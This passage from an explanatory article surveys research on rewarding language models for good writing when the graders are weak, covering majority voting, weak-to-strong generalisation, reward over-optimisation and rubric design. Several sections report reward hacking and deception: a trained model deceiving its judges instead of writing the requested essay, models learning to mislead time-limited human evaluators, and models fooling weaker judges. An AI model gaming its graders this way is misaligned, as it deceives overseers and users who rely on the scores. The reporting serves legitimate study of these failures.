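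Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the trained model and one from the original model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The original model was also the grader, so people usually preferred the trained model's stories to its grader's. People wrote the list of criteria, but neither humans nor a stronger model graded any stories during training.

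The method also did better than training on the whole fixed rubric at once, the approach of Gunjal and colleagues. GPT-5.2 judged each trained model's stories against the original model's, and the method won 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Comparing stories in pairs accounted for most of that lead, since pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric won 69.6%. The order of the criteria made little difference, as models trained with three random orders won between 73.9% and 81.0% of the time.

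On another set of writing prompts, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time, but its average rubric score for them fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100. The trained model still lost most of its comparisons with larger models, though its win rate rose from 12.1% to 40.0% against Qwen3-8B and from 1.8% to 27.9% against Qwen3-14B. A small model can evidently judge well enough to improve its own writing a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how far that improvement could go.

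### Problems a model can neither fix nor judge

Judging and writing use much of the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a statistic is false has no reason to avoid it when writing and may not object to it when grading. The gap between judging and writing ability should therefore be smaller when an essay's flaws come from ignorance than when they come from a lack of skill at composing.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether models fail at both tasks together. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each. The error might reverse a cause and its effect, leave out an essential detail, swap one name for another or invert a logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then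 tried to repair the answers, with and without feedback explaining what to fix.

The researchers next had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of repairs by Qwen3-8B. In each pair, only one repair had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct repair 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback.

So the judge was less accurate on the answers it couldn't improve alone. It was still right far more often than chance, so it could recognise many repairs that it couldn't have made. Part of the drop may reflect subtler errors, which are harder for anyone to notice and therefore harder to fix.

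A stricter comparison, limited to errors that Gemini 3 Flash itself had fixed only with the help of feedback, gave a worse result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, preferred the correct repair to the failed one made without feedback just 54.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 54.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, the judge chose the failed repair or declared a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that repairs without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to substance, and that the judges were biased towards the stylistic changes.

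A stronger judge can help when the writer is weak. Qwen3-8B picked the correct version of its own repairs 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That advantage shrinks when the best available judge is only slightly better than the writer, which is likely when a lab is training its strongest model.

These figures come from questions where an answer can be plainly wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also inserted errors into creative writing, but when people checked a sample, only 59% of the altered texts were clearly invalid, so they left that category out of the main results. For essays, the finding applies most directly to facts and reasoning. A judge might well recognise a beautiful sentence that it couldn't write, but miss that the same paragraph confuses cause and effect. Critiques and other help for the grader, covered in a later section, are meant to supply the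 knowledge it lacks.

### When graders' mistakes cancel

If five graders each pick the better of two essays 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority picks it about 84% of the time. There are ten ways for exactly three of them to be right, five ways for four, and one way for all five:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

A model trained on the majority choices of a panel of graders gets better feedback than any one of them could give. A single grader's random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many essays, but a panel removes much of the noise from each reward, so the model needs fewer essays to learn the same thing.

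The calculation fails when graders share a bias. Suppose they all love ornate prose, and in a fifth of the pairs the worse essay is the ornate one, so every grader gets those pairs wrong. On the other pairs each grader is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a larger panel helps much less:

| Graders | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared taste for ornament |
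|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With the shared taste, no number of graders can pass 80%. On difficult questions, a vote can even do worse than a single grader. If each of five graders has a 40% chance of recognising the better argument, their majority has a 32% chance. Averaging marks doesn't remove a shared taste either. If every grader adds a point for ornament, the average mark includes that point.

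The "council of LLM judges" that Karpathy suggested for writing will help to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text and several may prefer the same phrases and structures, so five judges may be worth far fewer than five independent readers. A developer could check this before training by measuring how often the judges are wrong about the same pairs of essays.

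### Chess players who outvote themselves

A chess experiment shows how much skill players' independent mistakes can hide. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, roughly casual level, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 or 1500. The models received no reward for good moves.

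The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from, but only when the researchers set the temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a program picks from a model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did, including blunders, and the researchers prove that such a mixture can't beat the best player in it. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among all the players. If weak players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

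Low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. The 1500 model did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The 1500-rated players' games were also less varied. Better players share more of their remaining weaknesses, which voting can't remove. The researchers stress that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

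Chess moves are easy to vote on because thousands of players face the same opening positions and have few moves to choose from. No two people write the same essay, so there is no majority essay to imitate, and the votes have to come from graders comparing the same texts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the question with invented facts that a model couldn't already know. The researchers simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, each in their own way. A model trained on everything the experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers note that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can fail.

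Abreu and colleagues' alternative is to rely on people who know the subject. A model can learn to do this from ordinary text if lawyers write more about law than other people do, because correct statements about law then become more common. Essay grading could be divided in the same way. An economist could judge the economic argument for banning cars and a literary editor the prose, each with the final say on their own subject. Abreu and colleagues also describe a model combining facts that no single expert knew together. This might help a writer connect two fields, but a grader who knows only one of them could fail to see that the connection is sound.

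### Strong models and weak labels

A strong model might also correct its teacher's mistakes because it is already more capable at the task than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this using a small model in place of the limited human grader. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could perform without the small model's errors.

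They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student with correct labels − weak teacher)

If a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. Recovering 0% means the student does no better than its teacher, and recovering 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

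On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker system from 2019. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The likely explanation is that a large model has already learned the relevant distinction during pretraining. The weak labels are accurate enough to identify that distinction, and the student then applies it more consistently than the teacher.

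This only works if the student doesn't copy the teacher's mistakes, since a student that reproduces every label exactly is no more accurate than the teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version of this for a simplified task of predicting numbers. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount that the student disagrees with the teacher's labels after training.

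The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task relevant to essay grading. Burns and colleagues found generalisation "particularly poor" for the reward model behind ChatGPT. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that reward models rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap, while the largest models often recovered over 50% on standard language tasks.

The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose that ordinary teachers pick the better essay 65% of the time and that a strong model trained on expert labels would do so 85% of the time. A strong model trained on the teachers' labels would reach 81% if it recovered 80% of the gap, but only 69% if it recovered 20%. Perhaps reward modelling is harder because a model's training text contains many standards of good writing, and a weak teacher's labels don't make clear which one to follow.

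Jan Leike, who worked on these experiments at OpenAI, described the reward-modelling results as "basically mostly flat" in a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). Leike took them as some evidence that training on human feedback would not scale to models smarter than the people grading them, because the models might have abilities that the feedback never brings out. Leike also warned that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small language models. A human grader may know less than a large model about most subjects and still have a better sense of what a reader needs.

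More recent work examines whether any gain lasts when the texts or the readers change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains strong reward models on preferences from weaker ones, then tests them on preferences that differ from those in training, a condition called preference shift. As its title indicates, an improvement on familiar data may not carry over. Reward models face a related problem when they are used to train a writing model, because the model's essays move steadily away from the ones that the graders labelled.

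## What happens when training goes past what the grader can see

Real graders rarely give every good essay the same mark, so training continues past the point where the grader can tell which essay is better, and pushes the essays towards whatever the grader happens to reward, such as metaphors. The mark keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

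### The rise and fall of true quality

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this from start to finish in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" scores instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they trained a language model on general requests, using a smaller reward model's score as the reward, and checked its progress with the 6-billion-parameter model.

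At first both scores rose. Later the true score levelled off and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This formula fitted the true score:

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and log is the natural logarithm. The number α (alpha) sets how fast quality rises early in training, and β (beta) sets how strongly the rise slows and then reverses. The starting model's score counts as zero. A similar formula, d × (α − β × d), fitted the results when the researchers picked the best of many drafts instead of training the model.

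Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.3, and the grade rises by one for each unit of distance. (Gao and colleagues found that the grade eventually rose roughly in a straight line, though they couldn't predict it precisely.)

| Distance d | KL divergence | Grade | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 144 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 400 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
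| 25 | 625 | 25.0 | −1.6 |

Grade and quality are almost equal at first. By a distance of 3, the grade is well above quality, which peaks at 7.4. At 20, the model writes no better than it did before training, and further training makes its writing worse. The grade rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watches only the grade sees improvement even as quality falls.

Gao and colleagues used data on up to 1,000 drafts to choose the formula for picking drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality.

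### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in grading can't explain the fall. Suppose each grade is the essay's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Choosing essays for their high grades then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors:

expected rise in quality = rise in grade × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

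If essay quality and the grader's errors both have a standard deviation of 10 marks, half of any rise in the grade comes from better essays. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks, the share is 80%. Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly than the grade but never falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, it learns to score them higher. A model trained on those scores then writes longer and longer answers, until some are far longer than any in the data and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

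An essay grader could go wrong in the same way with references. In student essays, more references may be a sign of more reading. But a model can add a reference to every sentence without reading anything more carefully, and the grader's training data would contain few essays like this.

### Penalties, data and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues tested several possible remedies. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but quality at any given distance was no better, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their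 training settings.

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of data. Their upper limit on the gain in true quality is:

largest gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of quality among possible texts, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all texts that could answer a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and provide no information about the rest. Even someone who could identify the best of those suitable texts would gain little from a larger pool. Similarly, choosing from 100 essays earlier gained only 7.4 marks more than choosing from 16.

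If p is one in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and ten million allow 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model doesn't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, on prompts that included code and mathematics. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

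The limit applies when developers collect all the comparisons before training. They can instead stop partway, collect new judgements on what the model now writes, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance into k equal rounds adds β × d × log k to the true score. In the example above, at a distance of 7.4, two rounds would raise the true score from 2.2 to about 3.8. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption over repeated rounds.

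### Fresh feedback from an expert

Ye and Benton tested fresh feedback on creative writing. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, served as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each story and then scoring it out of 100. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

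When the expert graded everything, about 100,000 texts, the average score it gave rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve. They then replaced the expert with a weak grader, a copy of the writing model that received the expert's grading instructions. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At the peak, training with the weak grader had achieved 8% of the possible gain for stories, about 3 points, and 39% for research plans, about 7 points. Even these results depended on the expert, because Ye and Benton used its scores to find the peak.

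To repair the weak grader, they trained the writing model until the expert model's scores for its texts fell, collected the expert's critiques of the latest texts, updated the grader and resumed training. They used two main methods to update the grader. In the first, the expert wrote a new rubric from ten examples of how its judgements differed from the weak grader's. They generated 20 such rubrics and kept the three that matched the expert's judgements most closely. In the second, they fine-tuned the weak grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

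| Grader used in training | Share of possible gain, stories | Share of possible gain, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, unaided | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with updated rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 100% |

For stories, the rubrics used about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number needed when the expert graded everything. Nearly all the benefit came from the first update, contrary to the assumption that each new grader is as good as the last. For research plans, updated rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data. The version for stories that used the least data started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 per round, while the version that got the full gain started with 20,000 and added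 10,000 per round.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained another grader on the same large number of stories but gave it only the expert's scores. Training against it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. When graders were trained on the same small amount of data, one given only critiques did as well as one given both critiques and scores. A critique identifies what is wrong with a story, but a grader given only a score of 62 has to infer the fault and may pick a feature that only happens to accompany weak stories.

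During training, each update brought the score-only grader back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement faded within a few hundred steps. Graders trained on critiques agreed with the expert for much longer. The first-order rule from the ceiling argument often predicted improvement here while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because quality can collapse suddenly, when stories become incoherent or far too long.

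A grader also needs to see texts like those the model will write later. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. For essays, this is a reason to spend part of the experts' time on drafts from late in training.

The expert in these experiments was a language model, so a share of 100% means satisfying Claude Opus. It was instructed to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and nobody tested whether readers enjoyed the stories more. Human experts would probably be less consistent. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

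### Whether a stronger grader helps

A better grader usually delays over-optimisation and reduces the damage. Gao and colleagues' result with larger reward models supports this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also found that a model quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge, and that weakening the judge further sped this up. The paper describes the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training, which will be common if people have to grade models more capable than themselves.

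Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, examined whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the writing model matters more. The task was school mathematics, where a program could check how often each judge accepted a wrong answer. In one pairing, a judge with 3 billion parameters graded a model with 0.5 billion, and in another, a 7-billion judge graded a 1.5-billion model. The 3-billion judge had the larger lead in both size and skill, but its model learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 27% to 86%, compared with 22% to 54% for the 7-billion judge.

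This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but with only 12 pairings Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the models they graded. Size did not reliably predict how well judges from different developers graded, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small model's wrong answers. The closest evidence on writing comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Wang reports that it found the grader's size mattered most in creative writing, even when the grader was already much larger than the writing model.

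In Wang's experiments, quality hardly rose early on. No pairing of model and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, and accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges. When the reward came from the correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model made no clear gain with either reward, so the judge doesn't fully explain its lack of progress.

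*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when a model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more plausible. They were tidy and, on average, shorter than before, so a simple check for padding would have missed them.

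Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after training. Zhou showed the answers to models from three developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The judges approved the same wrong answers more often than independent judges would have, so their mistakes didn't cancel out. Using the panel's verdict as the reward didn't solve the problem either.

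Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading did work. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%, and training with this judge didn't raise it again. This only partly carries over to essays. A judge could work out a statistic or a historical date before checking an essay's version, but there is no single correct essay on banning cars for it to work out. Zhou also shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap was only 9 percentage points. A model that already argues soundly produces fewer bad arguments that the grader could wrongly accept, but this doesn't limit how far its style can drift.

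### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied judges that reason in writing before they give a score. The researchers used scores from a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then used these judges to train language models on a broad mixture of requests.

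Every judge without reasoning led to severe over-optimisation. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak score, but neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it. By contrast, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave to models trained with the reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. One of these, a small model based on Llama-3.1-8B, also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3.

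Liu and colleagues then read 100 of this model's outputs and found that it consistently deceived the judges instead of doing what users asked. In the example they print, the user wanted a short essay and the model didn't write one. The deception worked on gpt-oss-120b even after they rewrote its instructions to guard against it, and also on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. Gao and colleagues had thought their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a grader and warned that their curves might fail for models that could. The curve did fail here, since the supposedly true score never declined.

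Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict the deception. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning judge used to train the deceptive model scored 86, and a larger judge without reasoning scored 88. Another reasoning judge, trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning, scored 85 and led to ordinary over-optimisation. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But a high score from a second judge is weak evidence that writing has improved unless people also read some of it.

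### Rubric scores that rise as answers get worse

Rubrics can lead to over-optimisation even when the judge applies each criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to check whether an answer was appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

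The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missing decision by adding easy extras. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the appropriateness score to 34.9. Adding conditions that cancel a group's credit and rewriting the criteria raised it to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. Shorter answers barely helped, and a KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

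*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported a similar reversal a few months earlier. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the earlier paper attributed the reversal to rubrics that omit important kinds of failure. The two explanations are compatible, since a weighted sum can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

In the comparison across subjects, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points in writing but fell by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. The researchers can't explain why writing was the exception, though they suggest that a model may work new material into a piece of writing instead of tacking it on. So the medical result doesn't show that rubrics make essays worse. However, the judges were all language models, and they may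 share preferences that human readers don't have.

A blogger who drafts essays with Claude asked a model for five versions of a paragraph, had a judge pick the best, and thought the winner was worse than the original. In blind comparisons between human paragraphs and a model's rewrites, the blogger then preferred the human text 90% of the time, while the judge preferred it 5% of the time. If both saw the same pairs, they agreed on at most 15% of them. With a judge like that, choosing among more drafts would make the result worse for the blogger.

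That result reflects one person's taste and one set of judging instructions, but it concerns essay prose directly, unlike the experiments in mathematics and medicine. The blogger got much better results by combining a program that counted stock phrases with several critics that each looked for one kind of flaw. In 40 blind comparisons, the blogger preferred the repeatedly revised prose about as often as the human originals, despite recognising some of the originals.

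### When the graders are people

Human graders are vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reading task is closer to essay writing, because the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators for this task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each program.

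| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on careful evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general user preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | up by 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The models learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the checks people usually made, although nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes.

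The time limits probably made this worse. Other people working without a limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so the questions were within human ability. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues didn't study essays. Still, an essay marker with 20 minutes and no chance to check the sources is in a similar position. Training on that marker's grades could produce essays whose errors are harder to notice, and the marker would think the essays were improving.

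### Loss of variety

Training can also make a model's essays more and more alike. In extreme cases, called mode collapse, the model keeps producing a few kinds of text that earn high rewards. A more discerning grader doesn't solve this problem. Ye and Benton ran into mode collapse even when the expert graded every story, and had to stop training by hand when it became too severe.

The formula for the odds gives one reason. Suppose two essays are equally likely at first and get rewards of 0.75 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, training makes the first about 150 times as likely as the second, although few readers would care about a difference of 0.05. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse follows from maximising average reward itself, even when there are several good answers. If two essays both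 get a reward of 1, a model that always writes the first has the same average reward as one that writes each half the time, so maximising average reward doesn't favour keeping both. The paper proposes correcting for how probable each outcome already is.

Grading essays one at a time can't reveal that they have become too similar. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output from a collapsed model may really be good on the qualities being measured. One such essay would impress a teacher, but thirty of them might all open with the same kind of anecdote and make the same three arguments. A judge can notice some of this if it sees many essays together and is told to assess their variety, but standard training rarely includes such a check.

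Adding variety to the reward brings back the original difficulty, because something has to measure variety. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems in different ways, with a language model judging how different the solutions were. The model learned what that judge counted as different rather than finding a wider range of methods, and a second judge not used in training gave the solutions lower scores for variety.

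Training doesn't have to make a model's writing less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content. The paper also found that some models' outputs are more varied than the human texts they are supposed to resemble, and that further fine-tuning on example texts corrected both faults. To closely match the probabilities of a varied set of texts, a model has to be about as varied itself, but a reward that scores essays one at a time doesn't require that variety.

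## Rewards taken from expert writing

People have published a lot of good writing, and editors, reviewers and prize juries have picked out much of the best. A developer can use those choices by rewarding a model for writing more like the experts. The developer assumes from the start that the expert's essay is better than the model's and corrects any grader that scores it lower, so the grader doesn't have to identify the better essay unaided.

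Ordinary imitation also uses expert texts, but a model trained with such a reward learns from how its own writing compares with the experts'.

### Judges that prefer the model to the expert

Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta first tested whether existing judges favour expert writing in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They took published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as both writer and judge. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The model's version also scored higher every time on standard rubrics that a language model generated for each missing section.

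Training on such grades would teach a model to write less like the experts. This is a fault only if the experts' versions are better, and nobody asked human readers to compare them. In the study described earlier, law professors mostly preferred models' answers to their colleagues'. But the rubrics were wrong to list the claims, methods and results of the whole paper. A replacement gained points for packing all of these into one section, while authors lost points for leaving details for the section where they belonged.

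### Learning criteria from the experts

The researchers' remedy is Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR). It starts from a set of instructions that tells a language model how to write a rubric for any paper, and improves those instructions until the experts win:

1. A model writes a replacement for the missing section.
2. A rubric-writing model reads the rest of the paper and follows the instructions to produce four to six weighted criteria.
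3. A judge scores the expert's version and the replacement from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the text is much longer or shorter than the original.
4. Another language model, the optimiser, reads the average scores and the judge's short reasons, starting with the sections where the expert lost by most. It then rewrites the instructions to widen the expert's lead.

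In the first trial, Li and colleagues used Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's own model, for the first three steps and Kimi K2.6 as the optimiser. They learned from 32 sections of eight papers and checked each round on 20 sections of five others. On the 20 check sections, the expert's average lead rose from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth of seven rounds, after turning positive in the fourth. The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. These final scores give a lead of only 2.3, so they probably come from a different round than the peak. Most of the change in the lead therefore came from lower scores for the model.

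The best instructions gave 35% to 40% of the weight to whether the text kept to the section's purpose, and a single detail that belonged elsewhere capped the score for that criterion at 5. The other criteria rewarded careful selection, concision and the right kind of precise detail. Much of this is sound advice, but some of it is closer to a stylistic preference. For example, the instructions forbid exact results in an abstract, although good researchers often include them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which presents another way of learning from experts, gives three exact percentages in its abstract.

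A rubric could also favour the experts by rewarding features that mark a text as human but don't make it better. To discourage this, the researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and didn't show it the texts. They also tested the learned rubrics on human papers of different quality. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6's replacements by 1.39 points, the middling ones by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. So the rubrics seem to track quality among human papers. But even the badly written papers beat GPT-5.6, so part of the experts' lead may come from writing like a person.

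A language model, Muse Spark 1.1, also helped to choose the experts. It rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the researchers learned their rubrics from the 13 it rated highest. The papers record the experts' judgement, but choosing them this way reintroduces some of a model grader's preferences.

### Training on the learned criteria

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. They used GRPO, with a much larger Qwen model grading each attempt by the learned rubrics. After one round of training, they learned new rubrics that separated the experts' writing from the improved model's, and trained again on both sets of rubrics. They then learned a third set, which they used only for testing. In principle, the loop ends when no new rubric separates the experts' writing from the model's.

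GPT-5.6, which had not graded during training, judged the final results. The scores are scaled so that the human version gets 10:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (testing only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
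| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training raised the score on the rubrics used in training but lowered the score on the second set by 3.4 points, which is another case of over-optimisation. The researchers created the second set to look for what had gone wrong. Another round of training reversed this drop.

The researchers rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained model first at 9.60, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. That lead comes from the first rubrics, which the model had trained on. The two models tie on the third set of rubrics, which is a good result for a model of this size because that set targets the trained model's remaining faults.

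The second column shows why a score near 10 doesn't mean that a model writes like an expert. Untrained Qwen and all but the two weakest of the other models tested scored higher than the human experts on those rubrics. The rubrics targeted the faults of one model at one stage of training, so models without those faults could outscore the experts whatever their other weaknesses.

People judged the papers only in a small preliminary test. The researchers read sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 to 2. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the trained model would occur only about once in 1,500 trials. However, the readers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove, and they compared the trained model with untrained Qwen, not with the sections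 they had written themselves.

### Stories and Wikipedia articles

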